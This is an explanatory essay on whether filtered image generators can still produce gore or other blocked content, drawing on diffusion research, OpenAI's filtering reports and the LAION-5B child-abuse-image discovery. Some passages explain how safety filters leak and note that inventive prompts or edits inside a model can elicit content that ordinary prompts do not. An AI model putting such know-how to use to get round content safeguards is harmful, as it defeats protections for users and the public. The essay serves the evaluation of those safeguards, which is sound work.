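# Can Image and Text Generators Produce Content That Was Filtered Out of Their Training Data?

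## How image generators are trained and filtered

An image generator is a computer model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large number of captioned images. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, released in beta in 2022, on hundreds of millions of such images from the internet. A collection of that size includes graphic violence and pornography, which developers generally do not want their models to generate. So before training, they run a classifier, the *training filter*, over the data and delete the images it flags. Once the model is in use, a second classifier, the *output classifier*, checks each new picture and blocks those that break the rules.

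Developers filter training images on the assumption that a model cannot draw what is missing from them, but this may be wrong. A model trained on images of boxing matches, bandaged arms and red paint, but no open wounds, might still be able to draw an open wound when a user asks for one. Developers of language models, which generate text, also filter their training data and face the same question.

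### From noise to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, and training a diffusion model starts with ruining pictures. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, an OpenAI paper on a direct predecessor of DALL·E 2, set out the procedure. Software takes a training image and adds random noise to it in many small steps:

xₜ = √αₜ · xₜ₋₁ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here xₜ₋₁ is the picture before the step, xₜ is the picture after it, ε is random noise, and αₜ is a number slightly below 1. Each step therefore keeps almost all of the picture and adds a little noise, and after enough steps only noise remains.

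The network learns to undo this. For each training example, the software picks an image and a step, adds the noise that would have built up by that step, and gives the network the noisy image, the step number and the caption. The network predicts the added noise. Its error is the squared difference between the real and predicted noise, ‖ε − ε̂‖², and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error. GLIDE's training took 2.5 million rounds of 2,048 images each.

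To generate an image, the software works in reverse, starting from pure static. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the image and the software removes a little of it. Nichol and colleagues used 150 steps for most of the samples in their paper. Their main network produced images of 64 by 64 pixels, and a second diffusion model enlarged them to 256 by 256.

Flow models are closely related to diffusion models. The software blends image and noise along a straight line, rather than adding noise in many small steps, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise to the image. For their experiments on unsafe images in *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a flow model.

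Training gives an image generator a general rule for making a noisy picture more like the pictures that go with a given caption. The generator applies this rule to a user's prompt instead of looking up a training image, so it produces some result for any caption, including captions that no training image had. Generators do sometimes copy training images, but when OpenAI's engineers had a model generate images for 50,000 prompts from its training data, they found only a few hundred true duplicates. Almost all were simple vector graphics with many near-copies in the dataset.

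The *text encoder* turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the denoising network uses as it cleans up the picture. Roughly speaking, the encoder conveys what the user asked for and the denoiser supplies its appearance. A further setting, guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. In GLIDE, the text encoder (about 1.2 billion parameters) and the denoiser (about 2.3 billion) were trained together on the same captioned images. Friedrich and colleagues instead took an already trained text encoder, froze its weights, and trained only the 1.2-billion-parameter denoiser. They note that some newer designs have no separate encoder.

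A frozen encoder has already learned from data that was not filtered for the image generator, so it may relate "wound" to "blood" and "flesh" even if the denoiser has never seen a wound. Nichol and colleagues found a similar effect with another component when they tested GLIDE (filtered), a small model they released after removing images of people and many violent images and hate symbols from its training data. In adversarial testing, they could not get it to produce a recognisable human. But when they steered it with CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a caption and that OpenAI had trained on unfiltered data, it produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The same CLIP model did about equally well with another publicly available image model, so the release added little new risk. The test still shows that a training filter limits only the parts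 trained on the filtered data.

### Checks, thresholds and errors

Commercial generators have other checks besides the two classifiers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a current product, describes filtering of the training data, a language model that screens each request before generation begins, and a monitoring model that examines the prompt, any uploaded images and the finished picture. DALL·E 2 had a simpler system, which OpenAI's product page described as filters on prompts and uploads, backed by automated and human monitoring.

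Test results for a whole product are weak evidence about the model inside it. OpenAI tested one of the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts it had written to produce violence or gore. It reported that 83.1% led to safe images, 16.3% were "blocked" and 0.64% led to a forbidden image that would have reached the user. The blocked share may include requests that a check stopped before the model had drawn anything, so it can't be used to determine how often the model would have drawn gore without the product's checks.

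Training filters and output classifiers work alike. The classifier gives each image a score, and the developer picks a *threshold* above which an image counts as flagged. *Recall* is the share of truly prohibited images that the classifier flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of permitted images that it flags by mistake. Suppose a developer has 10,000 images, of which 100 show gore and 9,900 do not, and tries two thresholds (the numbers are invented):

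| Threshold | Gory images flagged (recall) | Permitted images flagged (false positive rate) | Total deleted | Gory images left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 of 100 (70%) | 99 of 9,900 (1%) | 169 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 98 of 100 (98%) | 396 of 9,900 (4%) | 494 | 2 |

The lower threshold catches nearly all the gore, but about 80% of the images the developer deletes are now harmless, because harmless images are much more common. Two gory images still remain. At the same rate, a dataset of 300 million images would contain 60,000 gory images after filtering.

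Real classifiers make both kinds of error too. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) evaluates an output classifier that detects "racy" images (nudity or sexual content). On one test set, the final version caught 88.1% of the racy images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the others. The first version caught 88.9% but wrongly flagged 22.3%, so better tuning and cleaner training labels halved the false alarms while barely reducing the share of racy images caught.

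### The DALL·E 2 filter

In 2022, OpenAI described in unusual detail how it filtered graphic violence and sexual content from DALL·E 2's training data. For each category, staff specified what counted and gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples. These were few compared with the hundreds of millions of images to be filtered, so staff used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the images that people label next.

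One active-learning step dealt with false alarms. The engineers set the threshold low enough for the classifier to flag nearly every prohibited image it could detect, then had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, which gave the classifier many examples of harmless lookalikes to learn from and meant the labellers saw less gore. But this step could not find prohibited images that the classifier scored as safe.

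To find those, the engineers trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different portions of the labelled images and noted which violent or sexual images the versions tended to let through. They then searched the unlabelled collection for the images that looked most similar to these and had people label the results. This is a sensible way to find misses, but because the search starts from images that people have already labelled, both steps could miss a kind of gore unlike anything in the labelled set.

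Finally, OpenAI ran the classifiers over the whole dataset with thresholds that favoured recall. It reasoned that a developer can teach a model more later by training it on extra data, but that making a model forget is much harder. This removed about 5% of the dataset, or ten million images or more, most of which did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

OpenAI did not report how many prohibited images survived filtering, and its earlier work suggests that this is hard to establish. For GLIDE (filtered), Nichol and colleagues had tuned a similar violence classifier to miss fewer than 1% of violent images, and they found no misses in a separate batch of 1,024 images. If that batch was a random draw, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with undetected violence in up to 0.3% of the images, which would be almost 900,000 in a dataset of 300 million. The real number may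 well have been far lower, but the batch was too small to show that.

To test the DALL·E 2 filter, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. OpenAI reported that the filtered model "generally produced less explicit or graphic content" when prompted for it, but not that it produced none. OpenAI published no rate for either model and did not describe the prompts or how it judged the images. The Decoder, in its article *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer*, reported the result as "significantly less", a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

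DALL·E 3 is a weaker example of this. OpenAI also filtered the most explicit sexual and violent images out of its training data, and found that an early version could still make racy pictures. But "racy" covers much milder material than the filter targeted, so some of this ability could have come from images OpenAI kept on purpose.

The two GLIDE models also differed unexpectedly in how often they depicted women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated men almost exclusively. OpenAI suspected that the internet shows women in sexualised contexts more often and that its classifiers might also be biased, either of which would make the filter delete more pictures of women. Caption word counts were consistent with this, as filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

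OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. A small classifier estimated whether each image looked more typical of the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. If the odds were 80 to 20 in favour of the unfiltered one, the image counted four times. With these weights, the change in frequency shrank to about 1% for both words. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI also loosened its broad filters, partly for the same reason. However, weighting can only rebalance the images that remain, so it cannot bring back something the filter has removed completely.

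A filter can therefore change a model's output well beyond the content it targets, yet the filtered model still produced some graphic content, which OpenAI did not explain. A frozen encoder with outside knowledge is an unlikely source, at least if the two models followed the published GLIDE design, in which the encoder learns from the same data as the denoiser. The model may have learned from prohibited images that the filter missed, which is *leakage*, or it may have generalised from permitted images, by combining things it had seen only separately or by depicting injuries worse than any in its training data. If leakage was the cause, the prohibited output should fall almost to zero as the filter's recall approaches 100%, but if the model generalised, some will remain even when the filter catches every prohibited image.

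## The case that models can build blocked content from permitted images

A model that generates gore without having trained on any must have built it from images the developer allowed. It could do this in three ways, and good evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

*Interpolation* means producing a value between values seen in training. A model trained on grazed knees and severed limbs, with nothing in between, interpolates when it draws a deep cut. *Composition* means combining things that appeared only separately in the training images, such as a dog and a top hat. *Extrapolation* means producing a value beyond the range seen in training. If the worst injury in the training data is a grazed knee, a model that draws a severed limb has extrapolated.

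Whether a model must extrapolate from mild violence to produce gore, or can combine parts it was trained on, depends on how one describes an injury. If severity is a single scale from 0 to 10 and the training filter removes everything above 5, a picture at 8 is more severe than anything in the training data. But if a gory picture is a collection of parts, such as red liquid, exposed flesh and a human body, the permitted images may contain every one of those parts at full strength, and the model only has to combine them. The training data contain pixels and captions, not severity scores, so a network doesn't have to treat injuries as points on one scale.

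### Why a trained model makes new pictures at all

In theory, a diffusion model should not be able to take any of these routes. Yi, Sun and Li (2023) showed in *On the Generalization of Diffusion Model* that a network with the lowest possible training error would estimate the clean image as a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy input. As the noise falls, the closest image takes nearly all the weight, so the output ends up very near a training image. Real networks come close to this optimum but do not reach it, and Yi and colleagues concluded that this small difference allows the networks to produce new images.

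*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines where that difference arises. Adding random noise at level σ to an image's d pixel values moves the image a distance of about σ√d, so nearly all the noisy copies of a training image lie in a thin shell of that radius around it. Training teaches the network what to predict inside these shells and very little about the space between them.

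The researchers then took SiT-XL, a large model already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and measured how far its half-finished pictures were from the nearest shell. For noisy training images, this distance divided by σ√d stayed close to 1. During generation, it rose above 1 within a few steps, so for most of the process the network was handling inputs unlike any it had trained on. The network's freedom on these inputs mattered, because when the researchers trained models to match the copying optimum over a much wider region, the models reproduced training images instead of inventing new ones.

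Song and colleagues call the space outside the shells the "extrapolation region", but they point out that a model working there is, geometrically, interpolating among training images. Their result helps explain how a model can draw a picture that wasn't in its training data, but it isn't evidence that the picture can be more extreme than the training images.

### Mild smiles from clear ones

The best evidence for interpolation comes from work on images of faces. In *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024) filtered CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to keep only faces that were clearly smiling or clearly not. An image stayed only if five separately trained classifiers all agreed confidently with its label. The researchers then trained a diffusion model on the 60,000 most extreme images.

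Without guidance, the model produced clear smiles and clear non-smiles, much like its training data. To get mild smiles, the researchers used a second network, which estimated whether each half-finished face was smiling, to steer the image towards "smiling" and "not smiling" at the same time. They generated 10,000 faces this way and compared them with a perfectly even spread from no smile to full smile. The mean squared error was 0.13 with this guidance and 0.64 without it. The method still worked with only 5,000 training images, but less well.

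The five classifiers could have missed a few mild smiles, so the team repeated the test on artificial data where this could not happen. Each training image showed a small white circle in the left or right fifth of a black square. With the double pull, an average of 78% of the generated images over ten runs had the circle in the middle, where no training image had one.

This is good evidence that diffusion models can fill a gap in the middle of a range, but the gore argument requires them to extend a range. Deschenaux and colleagues removed the middle and kept both ends, whereas a filter against gore removes one end. The model also needed a special sampling method that an ordinary user typing a prompt would not use. Hair colour was a partial exception. After training on only blond and black hair, the model generated 10,000 faces without that method, of which 28 were in the intermediate range,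 and most of those had brown hair.

On extrapolation, they offered only a preliminary result. A classifier trained on synthetic images steered a diffusion model into drawing faces with green lips, which were absent from the diffusion model's training data. The missing concept came from a second network with broader training, as it did when CLIP steered the filtered GLIDE model.

### Unseen combinations of seen parts

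There is stronger evidence that models can combine familiar attributes in new ways. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on 28-by-28-pixel images of circles. The background was light or dark, and the circle was blue or red and large or small. The training set covered four of the eight possible combinations, with 50,000 images of each: a starting combination and the three that differ from it in one attribute. When the researchers asked for the other four, which differ from the starting combination in two or three attributes, the model drew all of them, and Ge and colleagues describe the results as high-quality and accurate.

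The model extrapolated beyond its training examples. If the eight combinations are the corners of a cube, the solid formed by joining the four training corners contains none of the other four. The model could reach points outside that solid because each individual attribute value had appeared in training.

The experiment follows a design from *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), which used circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. That study also trained a model on four of the eight combinations, and tracked when it could draw the others. By about the 20th pass through the training data, the model could draw combinations that differed from a training combination in one attribute. The small blue triangle differed from every training combination in at least two attributes, and the model suddenly began to draw it at around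 the 40th pass.

The suddenness has a simple explanation. A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if the size, colour and shape are all right, so the three success rates multiply. If each is 50%, the whole picture is right about 13% of the time, but if each is 90%, it is right 73% of the time. Okawa and colleagues put this into a toy model. If a network has probability p of learning any given ability at each training step, the probability that it has learned all n abilities after t steps is

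P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, a network needs 45 steps to have a 90% chance of having learned one ability, 66 steps for all three of three abilities, and 79 for all six of six. Requiring more abilities therefore delays the result, but not by much. The formula assumes that the network learns each ability independently and never forgets it, and these assumptions favor the view that models can combine what they learn. Still, if commercial generators roughly follow this formula, a developer cannot assume that a model will be unable to produce a scene just because the scene has many parts.

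The parts did not always have to be common. The model learned to change colour from about ten images of a large blue circle, although it needed more examples to learn to change shape.

Many different rules fit the four combinations a network was trained on, so Ge and colleagues asked why it should get the new ones right. They answer that the correct rule is usually the simplest. To test this, they trained a small network to output the same three numbers it received, using only values near the four training corners, and its output was also correct near the other four. They then trained comparison networks to be right near the training corners and deliberately wrong near the other four. These networks consistently needed larger weights, which the researchers used as their measure of complexity. The networks in this test were much simpler than an image generator, so the result supports the explanation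 without proving it.

If the explanation is right, filtering images out of the training data may not stop a model from producing similar ones. Suppose a model has learned to draw red liquid on floors, walls and clothes, and has also learned to draw skin. A rule that puts red liquid on any surface is simpler than one that makes an exception for skin. Deleting the pictures of bloody skin removes examples of the combination without training the model to make that exception.

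### When the ability is there but the prompt fails

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues found that a model can gain the ability to draw a combination of features before ordinary prompts will produce it. They trained models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 of each, and tested for small blue ones. In some of their five runs, ordinary prompts worked almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while in others they never did.

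The researchers then tried adjusting the numbers inside the network that represented "blue" or "small" and, separately, prompting it for a stronger blue than any in training. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps onwards, and neither worked before then. So the network had learned to combine colour and size, but in some runs the ordinary prompt did not produce the combination.

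The researchers found a similar gap in photographs. After two million training steps, a model that had seen no women in hats still did not draw them when prompted, but the researchers could make it do so by intervening inside the network. A developer who types "open wound" into a filtered model and gets nothing gory has therefore shown only that this prompt fails. A user who writes a more inventive prompt, or who can modify the model, may still get the image.

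The same experiments show where composition fails. When Okawa and colleagues chose training images in which one attribute value appeared only with triangles, the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this. Park and colleagues produced a related failure by deleting the word "red" from captions of red triangles, so that the network learned to associate red with triangles in general. As they deleted the word from more captions, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and eventually red ones.

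A model therefore needs to see each part alongside a variety of other things, with captions that name the part separately. Commercial training data probably meet this condition for common things such as blood-red liquid, and less reliably for rare ones. The toy experiments also gave the model a clean list of attributes instead of the kind of prompt a user would write. Okawa and colleagues found that their results held only partly for photographs, and they warn against applying the toy results directly to large models.

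### Gore as a combination

None of these experiments involved gore, but one can describe it in the same terms. Take three yes-or-no attributes: red liquid, exposed flesh and a living human body. Four kinds of ordinary picture match the four combinations that Ge and colleagues used for training:

| Picture | Red liquid | Exposed flesh | Living body |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty street | no | no | no |
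| Spilled red paint | yes | no | no |
| Raw meat on a butcher's counter | no | yes | no |
| A portrait | no | no | yes |
| An open, bleeding wound | yes | yes | yes |

The wound in the last row corresponds to the combination that took longest to appear in Okawa and colleagues' experiment. Its features all fall within the range of the permitted pictures, since real meat is as fleshy as a wound and paint can be as red and wet as blood. This makes the argument stronger if gore is a combination of features than if it is a point on a severity scale, where the model would have to extrapolate past the last example with nothing to show what changes as injuries get worse. To prevent the combination, the developer would have to remove one of the parts altogether, and a general-purpose image generator can hardly do without red liquid, food and people.

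However, the table leaves out the relations between parts. A picture of a person standing beside a butcher's counter and a spilled pot of paint has all three attributes, but it isn't gory. In a wound, the flesh has to be inside the body and the blood has to come out of it. Park and colleagues list relational concepts among the things their simple setup does not cover. A model that had only the first four kinds of picture might put a steak on someone's arm instead of drawing a wound.

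Pictures of surgery and stage make-up could supply the missing relations. A surgical photograph shows an opened body with blood in the right place, and the model would only have to replace the operating theatre with a street. Horror make-up shows what injuries look like on a walking, talking person. If the make-up is realistic enough, the model does not need to generalise, because a fake wound can look the same as a real one in a picture. If the filter permits cartoon gore, the model would only have to change the style from drawing to photograph.

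But a cautious training filter, such as the one for DALL·E 2, tends to delete harmless lookalikes such as images of surgery and special effects. Deleting them may have a benefit that false-positive counts don't measure, if a model could most easily learn to assemble a wound from some of these images. So composition is a serious threat when the filter keeps these images, and a more speculative one when it removes them.

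### How guidance pushes past the average

The argument from a severity scale does have something in its favour, which is guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the form relevant here. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it. The software then combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε̂(no prompt) + w × [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)]

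The number w is the guidance weight. At w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, it shifts the prediction further in the direction the prompt already moves it.

An invented example shows how this could increase severity. Suppose the pictures a model makes without a prompt have an average severity of 2, and those it makes for "an injured boxer" have an average of 4. In both cases, the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a guidance weight of 3, the new average is

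2 + 3 × (4 − 2) = 8

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived a more general version, in which the prompted images form several clusters around the unprompted average. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from that average by the guidance weight and also makes the results less varied. They report both effects in large pretrained image models, so the exaggeration also occurs outside invented scales.

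In the boxer example, about one prompted picture in 30,000 would have a severity of 8 or more without guidance, but half would with a guidance weight of 3. Guidance has made a rare value common, which isn't quite extrapolation, because a bell curve has no upper end and the training data could already contain an occasional picture at 8. This is still a problem for a developer whose filter missed a handful of severe images, because such images could make up a much larger share of the output than of the training data.

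### What happens when the data stop at 5

Now suppose the filter works perfectly and no training image has a severity above 5, though the averages are still 2 without the prompt and 4 with it. Early in generation, the picture is almost pure noise, so the network's best guess is the average. The combined guess is 3 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 8, and the picture moves toward a severity above 5. Near the end, little noise remains, and the closest match in the training data for a picture above 5 is 5, with or without the prompt. The combined guess is then 3 × 5 − 2 × 5 = 5, which pulls the picture back toward 5.

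Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved a result of this kind for two groups of data on separate, bounded stretches of a line. With exact predictions and strong guidance, the generated values crowd towards the outer edge of the prompted group but almost always end inside it. They also found that the values swing out and back during generation. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) adds that, with many groups in many dimensions, this crowding occurs only for groups on the outside of the collection. Violent images may well be such a group, but the group for a given prompt may not be.

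Real networks make prediction errors, so a model might exceed the ceiling at 5. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that, however small the average error, there are cases in which strong enough guidance sends nearly every result outside the data. The errors occur as the picture swings past the edge of the data, where the network has had little training, and they keep it from returning. But a picture outside the data doesn't necessarily show a worse injury. The researchers use their result to explain why very strong guidance distorts images, and smearing or oversaturating a picture of a boxer doesn't make the injury more severe. To turn a 5 into a convincing 8, the network's errors would have to resemble real injuries, and diffusion models often fail to extrapolate in this way.

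Composition also depends on the model departing from a perfect fit to its training data, because a perfect fit would make a bleeding wound no more likely than a severity of 8. In the circle experiments, though, the departures were orderly, and the network combined familiar parts correctly. Park and colleagues found that guidance helped with this too, but only after the network had learned to vary the parts separately. Strong guidance might then push a picture towards both the most blood and the most exposed flesh found in the permitted images. The result could be gorier than anything in the training data without either part exceeding its own limit.

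## The case that models stay close to their training data and that filters leak

A sceptic can accept that small diffusion models have drawn mild smiles and unseen combinations of circles, and still doubt that a filtered model can draw a wound. The sceptic thinks that models go only slightly beyond their training data, and that a filtered model that produces something prohibited probably learned it from examples the filter missed. These claims support each other, because the less a model can generalise, the more of its prohibited output must come from leaked examples.

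### A few pixels past the edge

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how far small models can extrapolate beyond their training data. They trained the models from scratch on simple 64-by-64-pixel drawings and chose which values, such as a circle's radius, appeared in them. In one experiment, the training circles had whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels, and the model received the requested radius as a number. A drawing counted as correct if it overlapped almost exactly with the right circle.

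The models were right every time on the training radii and 96.8% of the time on radii in between, such as 12.5. Beyond the range, all three training runs produced mostly correct circles up to a radius of 24, and all three failed from 27 onwards. Very large circles came out looking more like squares. At the small end, the models still managed a radius of 3 and failed at 1. The researchers ran similar tests for three other properties:

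| Property | Training range | Results outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | Reliable up to 24 and down to 3 |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre in each direction | 49% correct at 4.6 pixels outside, 11% at 5.8 |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 68% correct on average, but 32% to 100% depending on the run |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 52.5% correct for 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles |

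The largest circle a model could draw depended on the sizes in its training data. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 reached only 18, while one trained on 11 to 26 reached at least 32, so the first model's limit did not arise because large circles are inherently hard to draw. A developer who filters out the most severe images hopes that the remaining training data will limit the model's output in the same way.

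The limit was four pixels beyond the edge of the data, though, which is about a quarter of the 15-pixel training range. If the severity of an injury behaved like the radius of a circle, a model whose training data stopped at 5 on a ten-point scale might reach a little over 6. Nobody has shown that severity behaves this way, but the comparison illustrates what "slightly beyond" could mean.

The rotation results fit the sceptic's view least well. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on identical data, changing only the random seed. Four of them drew arrows at every missing angle with an average error below 2°, while three failed near 0°, the angle farthest from the training data. Two things made the task easier. The researchers supplied each angle as its sine and cosine, which makes 359° and 1° almost the same input, and no missing angle was more than 45° from a training angle. Still, because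 the results varied with the seed alone, a developer who finds no extrapolation in one model can't assume the same of the next model trained on the same data.

Several obvious remedies did little to extend the range. Training on eight times as many images made no difference beyond the usual variation between runs. A model about 14 times larger did better on average at position and count, but not at size or rotation. Stronger guidance, tested in a single model trained to use it, moved the upper size limit only from 22 to 24 pixels at weights up to 4. At weights of 10 or more, fewer than a tenth of the out-of-range circles were correct.

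The model did much worse when Sethi and colleagues replaced the numbers with sentences and passed them through a frozen CLIP text encoder. It drew none of the out-of-range sizes correctly and only 13.3% of the in-between sizes. This was one run with a small encoder, but people who use commercial generators also type sentences. A user who asks for "a much worse injury" may be giving the model very little to extrapolate from.

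A request outside the training range could also spoil the rest of the picture. In models trained on both position and size, asking for an unseen position cut the accuracy of sizes within the range from almost 100% to 8.9%. This fits the earlier point that strong guidance, by pushing a picture away from the training data, tends to distort it rather than make its content more extreme. Asking for an unseen size did not damage position accuracy in this way, so the effect depends on which property is out of range.

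These are drawings of circles and arrows, and Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply to photographs. For such simple drawings, the measurements are strong evidence that a model trained only on mild examples of a trait will not produce much more extreme ones.

### Combining outside the training data

A limited ability to extrapolate beyond the training data does not rule out combining familiar elements into something new. A model that assembles a wound from red liquid, flesh and a body does not need to go outside the range of its training data for any of them, so the sceptic also has to show that models fail at this kind of combination.

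Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, studied a common way of combining two concepts during generation. At each step, the software asks the network for three predictions: one for each concept and one for a neutral background, called the base. It then adds the first two and subtracts the third:

ε̂ = ε̂(couch) + ε̂(painting) − ε̂(base)

The method should produce a room with both a couch and a painting. It works if the network's predictions are exact and the two concepts affect separate parts of the picture. But a trained network makes errors, and they are largest where it had the fewest training examples. If couches and paintings rarely appear together in the training data, the method has to rely on the network where it is least accurate.

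Soiffer and colleagues first isolated this problem with clouds of points on a plane. The base cloud was round, one concept stretched it sideways and the other stretched it upwards. The correct combination is stretched in both directions, so many of its points lie in corners where the training clouds have few points. The researchers measured the distance between the generated cloud and the correct one, with zero as a perfect match. Exact formulas in place of a network gave a distance of 0.11, while a network trained on 10,000 examples gave 0.39 and one trained on 100 gave 0.97. When they changed the base so that the correct combination fell inside the training data, the network trained on 10,000 examples gave 0.07.

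They also tried a correction method that generates many candidates at once and favours those that best fit the intended combination. Outside the training data, this made the results much worse, raising the distance from 0.39 to 2.82 at its strongest setting. The method relies on the same faulty predictions, so it favoured the network's mistakes.

The team then tested realistic pictures of rooms. In the hard version, fewer than 2% of the images for each condition showed both objects. Couches and paintings sometimes appeared together in the results, but often one was missing. Couches and coffee tables never appeared together, and the pictures were badly warped. The researchers attribute the difference to space, because a painting hangs on the wall while a couch and a table have to share the floor.

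A wound is more like the couch and the table than the circles, because its parts change the same pixels. The flesh has to open up inside the body, and the blood has to run over the skin. The objection that models may struggle to assemble gore from its parts is therefore stronger than one would expect from the circle experiments, where colour and size can vary without affecting each other.

Soiffer and colleagues restrict their claim to "vanilla" models, which developers train in the standard way on observed conditions, with no design feature or extra training meant to help with new combinations. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no method applied during generation can efficiently fix such a model in these settings. They suggest that developers might do better with other designs, including latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed representation of the image. Stable Diffusion,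 one of the best-known families of generators, is a latent diffusion model, so the result may not cover it.

The room results are also limited because the software combined separate predictions instead of giving the model a single request for "a couch and a coffee table". An ordinary user types one prompt, which the text encoder and denoiser process together. Okawa and colleagues came closer to this by asking directly for a small blue triangle, which their model eventually drew. The room results therefore show that one way of combining concepts is fragile, not that a model cannot combine them.

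### Several objects in one picture

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, tested latent diffusion models with direct requests. They also objected that earlier successes came from experiments, such as Okawa's, that showed one object with continuously varying colours and sizes, so the training data densely covered the space of combinations. Real scenes contain several separate objects, and most pairings are rare.

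For their own test, the researchers rendered a sphere and a cube in ten possible colours each, giving 100 combinations. They withheld between 10 and 80 of these, but the model still saw every colour of sphere and every colour of cube. A second test paired colour with the number of spheres, and a third paired colour with the direction of one sphere from another. In all three, the models became worse at unseen combinations as the researchers withheld more of them. Larger training sets, up to 100,000 images, improved the results but did not remove the decline.

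When a model got a colour wrong, it usually chose a similar one, and when it got a count wrong, it was usually off by one. Requests for an unseen combination of colour and direction produced errors with no clear pattern, and this test also showed the steepest decline. A picture of a wound differs from a picture of a person standing next to a butcher's counter in how its parts relate, so this result weakens the argument that ordinary pictures supply everything a model needs.

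The researchers repeated the test with scenes of two realistic objects, chosen from ten kinds, in which one object sometimes partly hid the other. The models did well on pairs they had trained on, but when two objects had not appeared together in training, the models often drew just one or got the second one wrong.

But the decline depends on how much is missing, which partly supports the other side. Sethi and colleagues found that when each shape appeared in training with only two colours, their models drew about 40% of the unseen colour and shape combinations correctly. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 100% with four colours per shape, and was always 100% with six or more. Adding new pairings helped much more than repeating the same ones.

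A gore filter withholds a small part of the possible combinations. It deletes blood on torn flesh, but a set of hundreds of millions of images still shows red liquid on floors, glasses, shirts and faces. This filtering is closer to the condition in which models combined concepts successfully than to the one in which Jeong and colleagues withheld 80 of 100 combinations. The sceptic's better argument is that the filter may delete nearly every picture that shows how blood and flesh fit together in an injured body.

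### The model that could not draw people

Nichol and colleagues could not prompt GLIDE (filtered) to draw a recognisable human. This is the most striking practical success for a training filter. If models readily produced content missing from their training data, it should have produced at least a crude figure.

Leakage doesn't seem to explain the result either. People are among the most common subjects of photographs, so a filter that missed even a small share of them would have left many behind. Either the filter was extremely thorough or the model could not learn a human figure from the scattered examples that remained. The second possibility would be evidence against the view that every leaked image matters.

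But a filter against people also removes most of the faces, hands and skin from which a model could build a person, while a gore filter leaves healthy bodies, meat and red liquid in place. The GLIDE result is therefore good evidence that a model cannot easily produce a filtered subject when most of its parts are missing too, but it is weak evidence about combinations whose parts are all still available.

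It also rests on a failed search for prompts, and Park and colleagues found that such a failure does not prove the ability is missing. A more capable model might have done better with the same data.

### The images in LAION-5B

As evidence that leakage causes prohibited output, the sceptic can point to a case in which researchers attributed such output to the model combining separately learned concepts, and later found the prohibited images in the training data. Failures to generalise would not prove that leakage is the cause.

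By 2023, people were using openly available image generators to make sexual images of children. According to an Associated Press story carried by TRT World, anti-abuse researchers had thought the models did this only by combining adult pornography with harmless photographs of children. Courthouse News reports that the Stanford Internet Observatory, which researches online harms, had assumed the same in its earlier work.

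In December of that year, the group's chief technologist published the results of a search of LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion links to captioned web images. The German nonprofit LAION had compiled the collection, and developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how the team compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and used classifiers to find further candidates for outside organisations to verify. The team found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

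The true number was probably higher. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team had examined about 32 million entries, a small part of the dataset, and called its count of confirmed images "a significant undercount". Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the links his team checked no longer worked, although developers might have downloaded those images earlier. He guessed that the real total could be two to five times what the team had found.

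The discovery removed the main reason for treating these outputs as proof that the model had combined concepts. That explanation was plausible, but it relied on researchers' belief that the material was absent from the training data, which they had not established. Anyone who sees gore from a filtered model and concludes that the model invented it risks the same mistake.

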